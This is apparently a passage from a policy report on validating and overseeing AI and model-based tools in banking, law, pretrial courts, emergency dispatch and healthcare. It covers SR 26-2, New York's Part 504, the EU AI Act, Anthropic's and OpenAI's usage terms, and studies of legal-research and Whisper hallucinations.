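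Effective challenge is oversight of the model rather than of individual outputs. SR 26-2 does not specify who should review an alert or how long they should take, so a bank could have an excellent validation team and still have investigators who close each alert in a few seconds.

A bank that buys a model from a vendor still needs to validate it, though it can hire outsiders to do so. The agencies recognise that vendors may keep their code, data and methods secret, but they still expect sound practice to include understanding the model's design and development data and checking its accuracy in use. The bank should also document and justify any changes it makes to suit its own business, which would include moving the threshold.

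Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but the agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. A bank that uses a model early should pay more attention to its limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. For example, if a new type of fraud appeared on a Friday, a bank might use an untested model over the weekend but let it hold only transfers above $10,000, with an employee reviewing each hold.

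That exception seems sensible, since customers who are losing money can lose more while the bank waits. But the agencies do not define "urgent" or set a deadline for finishing the validation. A bank can set its own deadline by having the model switch off after 30 days unless the validators approve it.

### The limits of SR 26-2

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. Most small banks will therefore have little federal guidance on how to test the models they get from vendors, although they are the banks least able to work out how to test them on their own.

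The definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A simple limit on weekly cash deposits would probably not count as a model, although it can miss reportable cases just as a complex model can.

SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standard. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices. SR 11-7 was guidance too, but according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it was in effect a rule. The new wording makes it harder for examiners to treat SR 26-2 as a rule.

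A bank that skips validation is therefore in trouble with regulators only if something else goes wrong. For instance, its monitoring might be poor enough to breach the Bank Secrecy Act, which separately requires an independent audit function to test a bank's anti-money-laundering programme. Even then, regulators have limited when examiners may formally criticise a bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap those limits because of the growing risks from AI.

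The most important omission is generative and agentic AI, which the agencies excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a conventional fraud score but not an LLM that reads a customer's file and recommends closing the alert. Many output checkers are generative models, so they probably fall outside the guidance too. Detailed advice on these systems could soon be out of date, but the general principles, such as testing before use and letting independent experts object, would have remained useful.

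The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised that the agencies would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI "in the near future". More than seven months later, the request does not seem to have appeared. The OCC announced a similar request in a bulletin in 2021, but its *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to December 2.

In November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap by giving its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI (OCC, 2026). The framework, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. For example, a basic program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

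The OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves an output before it takes effect, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the choice may depend on the possible harm, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts and how many cases it handles. An employee who watches a dashboard while an AI agent sends 500 payments a minute may have the authority to stop it, but probably lacks the practical ability because they are unlikely to notice a wrong payment in time.

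Nearly every recommendation in the framework uses "may" or "could", and Morrison Foerster notes that it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. But a bank can use it to see what an examiner might ask. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now have something similar. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations in September 2026. An examiner's questions don't create a legal duty, but a bank that has never tested its tool will have trouble answering them. The state material should reach many of the small banks that SR 26-2 leaves out.

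### New York's Part 504

Part 504 of the New York banking regulations imposes a binding duty, which the state's Department of Financial Services has enforced since January 2017. It covers banks with a New York charter, foreign banks' New York branches, and licensed check cashers and money transmitters. It does not cover national banks, including some of the largest in New York City, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises them.

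Each firm must have a programme that monitors transactions for money laundering and other suspicious activity. The regulation calls for "end-to-end, pre- and post-implementation testing" of the programme. Where relevant, the testing includes how data move between systems, how the firm codes transactions, the logic of the detection rules, the validation of any models, and the final output. The firm must also keep checking whether its rules and thresholds still make sense.

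End-to-end testing can catch faults that a test of the model alone would miss. For example, a bank might replace its cash machines with ones that record cash deposits under the code for cheques. The rule for large cash deposits would still work on last year's data, but it would not be applied to the new deposits. Testers would find the fault the same day if they put a dummy deposit of $9,500 through a machine and waited for the alert. The hospital in Toronto found a similar fault in its kidney model only through a silent trial.

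Part 504 also requires the firm to write down how staff will investigate alerts, who decides which ones lead to a report to the authorities, and how they record the decision. The firm must use qualified staff or consultants and train them periodically. If it finds that part of the programme needs material improvement, it must document the problem and the plan to fix it.

By April 15 each year, the board or a senior officer must certify to the state that the programme complies. This gives someone with power over the budget a personal reason to ask whether the tests took place. In 2022, the department fined Robinhood Crypto, a cryptocurrency trading company, $30 million for failures in several areas, including a manual monitoring system that had become inadequate for the company's size and number of transactions. The department also found that the company should not have certified its compliance.

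The regulation does not specify how accurate a monitoring programme must be, so a firm could test its programme carefully, find that it misses many suspicious transactions, and argue that the result is acceptable. But the firm would have to make that argument in documents that the state can inspect. The testing requirement applies whether the programme uses a fixed cash limit, a machine-learning score or an LLM that screens transactions, or is run by hand.

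## Rules for lawyers, courts and emergency dispatchers

Part 504 requires a financial firm to test the system that raises its alerts. The rules for US lawyers mostly cover the finished document, whichever tool helped to write it. California requires the risk scores that judges see before trial to be tested on local cases.

### The lawyer's duty to check

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organisation of US lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence and honesty towards the court, to their use of it. Before filing a document, a lawyer must check any AI output in it for accuracy, including legal analysis and citations. For other work, how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

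The opinion is only advice, but state authorities can discipline lawyers under the conduct rules it interprets, and courts can also penalize them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Florida has since amended its court rules to require filers to verify that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

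None of these rules requires a lawyer to measure how often a tool is wrong. Opinion 512 comes closest, with an example of a lawyer using a tool to summarise a large number of long contracts. She does not necessarily have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts and found them accurate. This is a simple form of local validation, but the opinion does not specify how many contracts are enough. If she finds no errors in 30, up to about 10% of the other summaries could still be wrong, according to the rule of three.

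The test is also optional. It lets a lawyer check less, and a lawyer who reads everything never has to run it.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024), published in a law journal in 2025, reports the best-known independent test of AI legal research tools. It covers tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest providers of US legal databases. These tools search a collection of legal documents and use an LLM to write an answer from what they find. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, wrote more than 200 questions, registered them in advance and checked each answer by hand.

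An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a point. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, working without a legal database, on 43%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%, and their remaining answers were incomplete. With about 200 questions, the margin of error is 5 to 7 percentage points, so the gap between the two legal tools is unlikely to be due to chance.

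Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested its Ask Practical Law AI, which it said was the wrong product for such questions. The researchers added the Westlaw tool after the company gave them access. Thomson Reuters then said its own tests, based on how customers use the tool, showed about 90% accuracy. LexisNexis responded that it had promised that the cases its tool links to are real, not that every answer is right.

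Thomson Reuters's objection to the questions has merit. Some contained a false premise, such as asking why a judge dissented in a case where she had joined the majority, and lawyers probably ask few questions like that. The 33% is therefore not the error rate for everyday research. But nobody outside the company can check the 90% figure without seeing the questions and grading behind it.

The LexisNexis defence is weaker because a link to a real case is little help if the case does not support the argument. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues also suggests that a plausible source makes people less likely to reject a wrong answer.

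Even the vendor's own figure justifies checking every answer. Suppose a lawyer uses ten answers in a brief and the errors are independent:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Briefs with at least one error, unchecked | Briefs with at least one error if the lawyer catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 17% | 84% | 16% |
| 33% | 98% | 29% |

A firm that knew which row applied to its work could decide whether one person's check was enough or a second lawyer should repeat it.

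The tools in the Stanford test date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison on about 200 US legal research questions. ChatGPT and three specialist legal products scored 74% to 78% overall, and a group of lawyers scored 69%. The comparison did not include Westlaw or Lexis, so it does not settle the earlier argument. A firm could learn more by testing its current tool on 100 questions that its own lawyers have already researched.

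### Fabricated citations and what the courts look at

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on material that AI had made up. According to the legal AI company Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 in late December 2025, so the number roughly tripled in less than ten months.

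More lawyers and people representing themselves now use AI, judges are looking for invented cases, and Charlotin may have added older decisions to the database, so the threefold increase does not mean the tools have become three times as unreliable. The database also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many filings used AI, and no court counts those filings.

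A typical entry gives much more detail about the filing than about the tool. For a case decided by a federal court in Maryland in January 2026, Charlotin records one invented case, one invented exhibit or submission, and four misrepresented ones. He lists the responsible party as a lawyer and the AI tool only as "implied". A judge can find that a lawyer failed to check a citation without knowing which product generated it or how often that product invents cases.

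Punishing the lawyer makes sense, since the lawyer signed the document and could have looked up the case. The penalty gives other lawyers a reason to check, but it doesn't remove the tool from other firms or create a record of the errors that careful lawyers corrected. If a tool invents one case in every 500 answers, each lawyer may see the problem once a year and treat it as a fluke. A firm with 200 lawyers could see the pattern if its lawyers logged each correction, though neither Opinion 512 nor Rule 11 calls for this.

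When lawyers use AI to select documents for the other side, courts sometimes examine the tool's performance through methods such as elusion sampling. Checking only the documents handed over would not be enough, because the other side cannot look up a document it never received.

### Validating pretrial risk scores

In many US courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial receive a score from a tool that estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. California's Senate Bill 36, passed in 2019, requires each local agency that uses such a tool to validate it at least once every three years.

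The law, *California 2019 SB36 Chaptered* (California Legislature, 2019), defines validation as measuring the tool's accuracy and any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. The agency must use its own most recent data or, if those are unavailable, data from a similar place in California. It must also publish the validation studies and explain how the tool weighs each item, so it cannot choose a tool whose developer keeps the scoring secret.

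This duty of local validation is much clearer than anything in the device rules or the bank guidance. But the law sets no minimum accuracy and states no penalty for an agency that skips the test. It also does not require an agency to finish validation before first using a tool.

San Francisco has used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) since 2016. It is a simple points scale, not a machine learning model, and uses nine factors, such as age and previous missed hearings. Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropic organisation, developed it from 750,000 cases in nearly 300 places. In 2021, Skog and Lacoe tested it on 9,881 San Francisco cases in which the defendant had been released (*Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*).

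The AUC was 0.63 for missed hearings, 0.62 for new arrests and 0.66 for new violent arrests, which the researchers call fair to good by the standards of the field. The calibration was much worse:

| Score for each risk | Attended every hearing: national data | San Francisco | No new arrest: national data | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 90% | 66% | 90% | 67% |
| 3 | 80% | 49% | 77% | 45% |
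| 6 (highest risk) | 60% | 34% | 45% | 26% |

A judge who relied on the national figures would have expected one in ten defendants with the lowest score to miss a hearing, but in San Francisco one in three did. The AUC could not show this difference because it depends only on how the scores rank people.

An earlier test on San Francisco's past cases, run before the launch, had also been too optimistic, finding that 84% of people with the lowest score attended every hearing. Skog and Lacoe suggest that some of the difference arose because that test calculated scores from San Francisco's own records, which omitted arrests and prosecutions elsewhere. But these omissions seem likely to have had the opposite effect, because they would give some high-risk people low scores, which should lower the low-scoring group's attendance rate. The gap in new arrests is easier to explain, because the earlier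 test counted only arrests in San Francisco and the later one counted arrests throughout California.

The PSA also gives judges a yes-or-no warning of violence. Of the people it flagged, 36% were later arrested for a violent offence, compared with 16% of the others. But it flagged relatively few people, so the published figures imply that only about 23% of those later arrested for a violent offence had been flagged. A judge should therefore take little reassurance from the absence of a flag.

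Skog and Lacoe also found racial differences. The AUC for violent arrests was 0.62 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants, with a smaller gap for new arrests in general. Among people with a score of 4 for missed hearings, 49% of Black defendants attended every hearing, compared with 32% of white defendants. A judge who treated the two groups' scores as equivalent would have overestimated Black defendants' risk of missing court relative to that of white defendants.

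The test could not show what the 3,530 people who stayed in jail until their cases ended would have done if released. Nearly a third of them had the violence flag, compared with 12% of those released. Their outcomes are missing because they were detained, just as outcomes are missing for emergency calls when nobody sent an ambulance.

By the first court hearing, judges had declined to release 30% of the people recommended for release and had released 27% of those whose release was not recommended. This shows that human oversight was active, but not that it improved the decisions. The recommendations also reflected San Francisco's own rules for certain charges, which changed the PSA's recommendation in 26% of the released cases.

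After hearing the validation's first findings, the non-profit organisation that runs the assessments asked Arnold Ventures to help it make changes. SB 36 had required the validation but not this response.

When a tool is retested, the newest data are not necessarily the best guide to later years. Sonoma County's second validation, *Sonoma PSA Validation* (2023), covered July 2020 to January 2022, when the pandemic had changed who was in the programme.

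Small counties may struggle to produce the data. SB 36 also provides for annual statewide reports on release decisions and outcomes, but in late 2024 only the 17 courts from a state-funded pilot programme had systems that could supply the data for these reports, according to the Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024). Four of the pilot counties had already stopped sending case-level data, and Los Angeles had paused while it upgraded its systems. The council has helped with the validation duty by producing studies of four tools used in the pilot courts, according to its *Pretrial Release*. Pooling counties gives each study more cases but can hide a tool's poor performance in one county.

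### AI output as evidence

Courts also have to decide whether a jury should see an AI tool's output. When an expert witness relies on AI, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires the party calling the expert to show that the method is reliable. The rule does not clearly apply to a non-expert witness, such as a police officer who ran a facial recognition search without knowing how the software works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents an article in which law professor Jeffrey Bellin warns that no rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

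Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, revised the proposal in May 2026 after public comment. Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate.

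Under a note to the draft, judges should consider whether the process has been "validated in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand", whether the training data represent the relevant population, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. These criteria come very close to requiring local validation. For example, a party could not rely on a facial recognition test that used passport photographs if the image in the case came from a blurred security video at night.

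The proposal has stalled, however. In May the committee decided not to recommend the rule, and in June the committee above it sent the draft back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A symposium on whether the rule is needed was scheduled for October, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI rules project.

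Commenters on the first draft disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. A few wanted to wait to see how AI develops, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many also thought the original phrase, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. Bellin would instead use hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements in court. The committee thinks hearsay law probably does not apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with software.

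If Rule 707 took effect, a judge could use it to keep an unreliable facial recognition match from the jury, but by then the police would have used the match to arrest someone.

### Emergency calls under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists emergency call handling as a high-risk use of AI. The listing covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, or sets the order in which they respond. It also covers systems that triage patients in emergency healthcare. According to the Act's preamble, these systems are high-risk because they make decisions in situations critical to people's lives, health and property.

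The software in the Copenhagen trial would probably qualify, because it evaluated live calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Software that only translates a call may not qualify, although a mistranslated symptom can also send an ambulance to the wrong patient first.

The duties for these listed uses were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Act divides them between the provider, its term for the developer, and the deployer:

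| Article | Who | Main duty | In a dispatch centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks and test the system before sale or first use, against measures and thresholds set in advance | The developer tests how many cardiac arrests the software recognises |
| 13 | Provider | Write instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits | The instructions warn that accuracy falls on noisy calls |
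| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | The dispatcher can dismiss an alert |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers with real authority, and monitor use | The centre trains dispatchers and reports serious failures |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess effects on people's rights before first use | The centre considers callers who speak another language |

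Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a system's design should help overseers stay aware of automation bias. This is an improvement on rules that assume human review works, but the Act does not require anyone to measure how many of the tool's errors overseers catch.

The list includes AI that helps a judge research or apply the law, but not a law firm's own research tool. It includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Many of the monitoring tools that banks and lawyers use therefore fall outside these duties.

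### Whether the Act requires local validation

No article directly requires a dispatch centre to measure a purchased tool's accuracy on its own calls before using it. Article 26 requires monitoring once the tool is in use. Article 27 applies beforehand and requires the centre to describe who could be affected, what could go wrong and how people will oversee the system, but the centre could do all of that without running any calls through the software. In similar cases, it may also rely on an assessment that someone else has already made.

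Some of the other duties come close to requiring local validation. Under Article 10, the provider's data must reflect the setting where the system is meant to work, including its geography, as far as the intended purpose requires. A company that sells call software in Austria could not safely rely on recordings from Hamburg alone. Under Article 26, a deployer that controls the input data must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. A dispatch centre can hardly know that its audio is suitable without comparing it with the developer's data, but that comparison would not count the cardiac arrests the software misses.

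The strongest way to require a local test is through the provider's instructions. If the provider writes that each centre must run the software silently for two months and choose its own threshold, Article 26 makes this a legal duty. But the provider then decides whether the duty exists, and a company that wants quick sales has a reason to keep its instructions short. A centre can also ask for a local test in the contract.

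A centre that builds its own software, however, becomes the provider and must do the testing under Article 9, presumably on its own calls. A deployer can also become the provider by substantially modifying a system it bought. Adjusting a threshold within the range the developer planned for should not have this effect, but a centre that retrains the model on local calls may take on all of the developer's duties. That could discourage the local work that helped some hospitals with the Epic model.

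The Act requires developers to test their systems and deployers to supervise them, which makes local validation likely but not certain. Its penalties are heavier than those behind most of the US guidance. A company that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. However, each country decides how far such fines apply to public bodies, which run most dispatch centres.

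### Dispatch standards in the US and UK

US dispatch centres have long had standards for reviewing calls, but these were written for people. A 2015 standard from the Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials and the National Emergency Number Association recommends reviewing at least 2% of calls. Reviewers listen to recordings and judge how well the call-taker followed procedure.

A centre could adapt this to check an AI tool, but a random 2% of calls contains few emergencies of any one kind. In a centre with 100,000 calls a year, 2,000 of them about cardiac arrests, the sample would include about 40 arrests, too few to estimate the software's sensitivity precisely. Reviewing every confirmed cardiac arrest would work much better, including those that neither the software nor the dispatcher recognised.

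The National Health Service in England puts more of the duty on organisations that deploy health software. Its safety standard DCB0160 applies to these organisations, including ambulance services, while a companion standard covers manufacturers. Before the software goes live, the organisation must identify how it could harm patients in that setting, record each hazard and its response, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A clinician with safety training oversees the work.

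This requires the ambulance service to consider its own callers, staff and fallback arrangements before anyone depends on the tool, which the EU's Article 26 does not clearly require. But the service only has to manage risk, not reach a particular level of accuracy. It could list "software misses a cardiac arrest" as a hazard, name the dispatcher as the safeguard, and never measure how often the software or the dispatcher misses one.

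## Developers' warnings and terms of use

In addition to regulations, a hospital or ambulance service may have to follow terms of use set by the company whose AI model it uses. Many newer monitoring tools run on general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A developer can discourage or restrict high-stakes uses through cautions in its documentation, contract terms, software blocks, or access limited to approved customers.

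Warnings are easy to write, but customers can ignore them. A developer can cut off a customer's access for breaking a contract term, but only if the developer finds out. Technical blocks also work on dishonest customers, but they are hard to restrict to prohibited uses. A student's question about chest pain can look much like a hospital's request to assess a patient, so a filter that stopped the hospital would also stop many students. Requiring approval lets the developer ask about a use beforehand, but someone has to read every application.

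In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). About two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register and turned to monitoring instead. It still approves some uses case by case, including law enforcement. Anthropic blocks some outputs automatically and lets certain customers, such as those in cybersecurity and the life sciences, apply for adjusted safeguards. For an ordinary hospital, bank or law firm, the contract term matters most.

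### What Anthropic requires

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on November 12, 2026, sets extra requirements for recommendations in eleven high-risk areas: legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits and services, and decisions about legal status or disputes.

Finance is described as covering personal investment and tax advice, but not the screening of payments. The list includes closing a customer's credit line but does not appear to include freezing a suspicious transfer. Much of banks' use of monitoring tools therefore seems to fall outside the requirements, as it does under the EU's AI Act.

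In the listed areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, a licence if the law requires one for that work, and the authority to change the output. The reviewer remains responsible for the output's accuracy. The deployer must clearly tell the person affected that AI helped produce the advice or decision, but does not have to name the model.

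Anthropic's demand for human oversight is more specific than most, since it covers both the reviewer's skill and power to disagree. It is less clear about how long a review should take. ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna approved insurance denials in an average of 1.2 seconds. That is presumably too short for a meaningful review, but Anthropic does not say whether 30 seconds would be enough.

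The rules for physical equipment depend less on the reviewer's attention. If Claude adjusts a drug pump without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch the pump and stop it at any time. The pump must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, and the pump or a separate controller must enforce any limit on the dose, whatever the model's output. The limit works even if nobody notices a wrong instruction, though the instruction could still cause harm within that limit.

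Anthropic excludes several activities from the review requirement, including giving general information, applying a fixed formula, and internal drafting, summarising or analysis that is not the final recommendation. Tools that monitor and report on equipment without controlling it are exempt from the rules on physical actions. That exemption would cover software that reports a faulty pump, but probably not software that diagnoses sepsis from a patient's readings, because a diagnosis is a medical recommendation.

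Where the law permits, a deployer can also skip review when it pays an insurance claim, approves coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, grants eligibility for a healthcare service, or grants or continues a public benefit. The decision must be wholly favourable to the person, so an insurer that pays $800 of a $1,000 claim still needs a reviewer. This exemption seems sensible because it leaves reviewers more time for decisions that could hurt someone, and an insurer already has a financial reason to look for claims it should not have paid.

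In criminal justice, Anthropic bans any use of its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, detain, prosecute or sentence. A California county therefore could not use Claude to produce pretrial risk scores for its judges, however carefully it validated them.

The policy does not require deployers to measure how often the model is wrong on their own cases. Under the closest provision, users who connect a model to hardware should understand what could go wrong. A clinic could comply with the policy by having a doctor read every output, without counting the model's errors or how many the doctor catches. The trials of physicians who received flawed advice give little reason to assume the doctor would catch most errors.

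### From consumer-facing uses to everyone

Anthropic announced its first requirements for high-risk uses in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), because some decisions have serious consequences for individuals and need specialised expertise. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, listed seven high-risk areas. In these areas, a qualified professional had to review decisions about individuals and advice given to consumers or the public.

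In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the requirements to "consumer-facing" outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The company called this a clarification, but it created a gap. A hospital that used Claude to rank patients and showed the ranking only to its nurses could argue that the requirements did not apply because no consumer saw the output, even though the ranking affected how long patients waited.

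The current version removes that limit and covers anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, explicitly including triage. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) again presents most of the changes as clarifications, but a hospital that relied on the 2025 wording may now need to add a reviewer.

### A triage ranking under the policy

Suppose an emergency department gives Claude the nurses' notes on everyone in the waiting room. Whether the policy requires review depends on what the model does with them:

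| Use of the model | Does the policy require review? |
|---|---|
| It ranks patients, and the queue changes automatically | Yes, so this use breaks the policy |
| It ranks patients, and a triage nurse approves or changes each new order | Yes, and the nurse provides it |
| It summarises the notes, and the nurse ranks the patients | Probably not, because the summary is internal analysis |
| It applies a fixed points scale to the patients' vital signs | No, if the model exercises no judgment about the patient |
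| It ranks patients in a silent trial | No, because nobody acts on the ranking |

The exclusion for summaries is the weakest part of this scheme. If the model leaves a patient's chest pain out of a summary, the nurse may put that patient at the bottom of the queue, just as if the model had ranked the patient there. A hospital should treat such a summary as high-risk even if Anthropic does not.

Approval could also become a formality, because the order might change every few minutes in a busy department, and a nurse who has to approve it each time may stop reading it. The waiver for favourable decisions does not cover a place in a queue, and moving one patient up moves another down. The hospital must also tell patients about the AI, but Anthropic does not specify when, so staff could presumably wait until an unconscious patient wakes up to tell them.

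An ambulance service that used Claude to rank medical calls would probably have the same duties, with the dispatcher as reviewer. Ranking police calls is riskier under the policy because recommending which reports officers should investigate could fall under the criminal justice ban.

Anthropic monitors use and can warn, limit or suspend a customer that breaks these rules. But at most it can see the notes the hospital sends and the ranking the model returns. If the hospital started letting the ranking reorder the queue without nurses' approval, its messages to Claude would look the same.

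### How OpenAI's terms differ

OpenAI's terms are broader and less detailed. Under the version in force since November 20, 2026, customers may not build or offer tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials.

The previous version, from October 2025, banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without such involvement. ChatGPT kept answering medical and legal questions, though many users thought it would stop, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, described the change as essentially an attempt to limit liability. The new wording is clearer about who has the duty. A company that sells an app for advising tenants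 has it, but a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own lease does not.

OpenAI separately bans the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include medicine, law, insurance, financial activities and essential government services. The two companies' policies differ in several ways that matter to a deployer:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A person qualified in the field who can change the output | A licensed professional for licensed advice, otherwise any human |
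| When | Before the advice or decision takes effect | Not specified |
| Telling the person affected that AI was involved | Required for high-risk recommendations | No general requirement in the usage policy |
| Automatic approval of favourable decisions | Allowed in some cases | No stated exception |
| Law enforcement decisions | Banned | OpenAI must approve the use |
| Test on the deployer's own cases | Not required | Not required |

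A bank that automatically freezes suspicious payments would probably need human review under OpenAI's terms, because a freeze can materially affect a customer. But OpenAI does not say that the review must happen before the freeze, so the bank could plausibly comply by freezing a payment immediately and having an employee check it within the hour. This is probably the only workable arrangement for fraud that takes seconds.

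### The warning on Whisper

OpenAI had fewer ways to restrict Whisper, the speech-recognition model it released in 2022, because anyone can download it. Whisper transcribes speech and does not flag anything itself, but a tool that screens calls or medical notes may depend on its transcripts.

OpenAI warns in its *Whisper* model card that transcripts may contain text that nobody spoke. It recommends against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and strongly recommends "robust evaluations" in the user's own setting before deployment. It acknowledges that it cannot restrict people to the intended uses once the model is public. Developers cannot take back downloaded copies of a model, although they can suspend customers who use it on their servers.

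In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured how often Whisper invents text. They ran 13,140 recordings, averaging ten seconds, through OpenAI's online version of Whisper twice in April and May 2023. The speakers were people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented passages usually changed between runs, so the researchers checked by hand the transcripts that differed and were longer than what the speaker had said.

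Whisper's transcripts of 187 of the recordings, or 1.4%, contained made-up text. In one, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl. About 38% of the faulty transcripts contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false family relationship. The true error rate was probably higher, because the method missed any made-up text that was identical in both runs.

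Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of people without it. Longer pauses seemed to partly explain the difference, and the researchers suggest that very elderly people and non-native speakers could be affected for the same reason. A hospital that tested Whisper only on its doctors' fluent dictation could therefore miss a problem that appears when patients speak.

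Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool based on Whisper by October 2024. The company Nabla had adapted the model to medical language so that it could transcribe and summarise consultations, and estimated that clinicians had used the tool for 7 million visits. Schellmann was also a researcher on the *Careless Whisper* study.

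Their article also quotes a researcher who found invented text in eight of every ten public-meeting transcripts he inspected. Much of the gap between this figure and 1.4% could come from the length of the recordings. An hour-long meeting contains 360 ten-second stretches, and if each had a 1.4% chance of containing invented text, almost every meeting would have at least one invention. Neither figure measures the error rate of Nabla's tool, which used an adapted model on different speech.

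OpenAI replied that it continually studies how to reduce hallucinations and uses feedback when it updates its models. Nabla said it knew about the problem and was addressing it, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. Nabla also used clinicians' edits and comments to detect invented content, according to Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*.

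Edits are useful evidence, but only of the errors that clinicians notice. If a doctor approved a note with an invented symptom, Nabla would record no correction. Nabla also erased the original audio, citing data safety, so nobody could later compare the note with what the patient had said. Deleting recordings protects patients' privacy, but a company could limit the privacy risk by keeping a small sample, with consent, just long enough to check the notes against it. Burke and Schellmann did not identify any patient harmed by an invented passage, and noted that confidentiality makes such harm hard to detect.

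### What has changed since the study

Whisper had improved by December 2023, when Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings and found invented text in only 12. Chance alone probably does not explain the drop, since their totals imply that 125 of the recordings had produced invented text in both earlier runs. The overall rate is less certain. In a random sample of 250 recordings from the full set, one had new invented text (0.4%), but with so few recordings the true rate could be about 2%.

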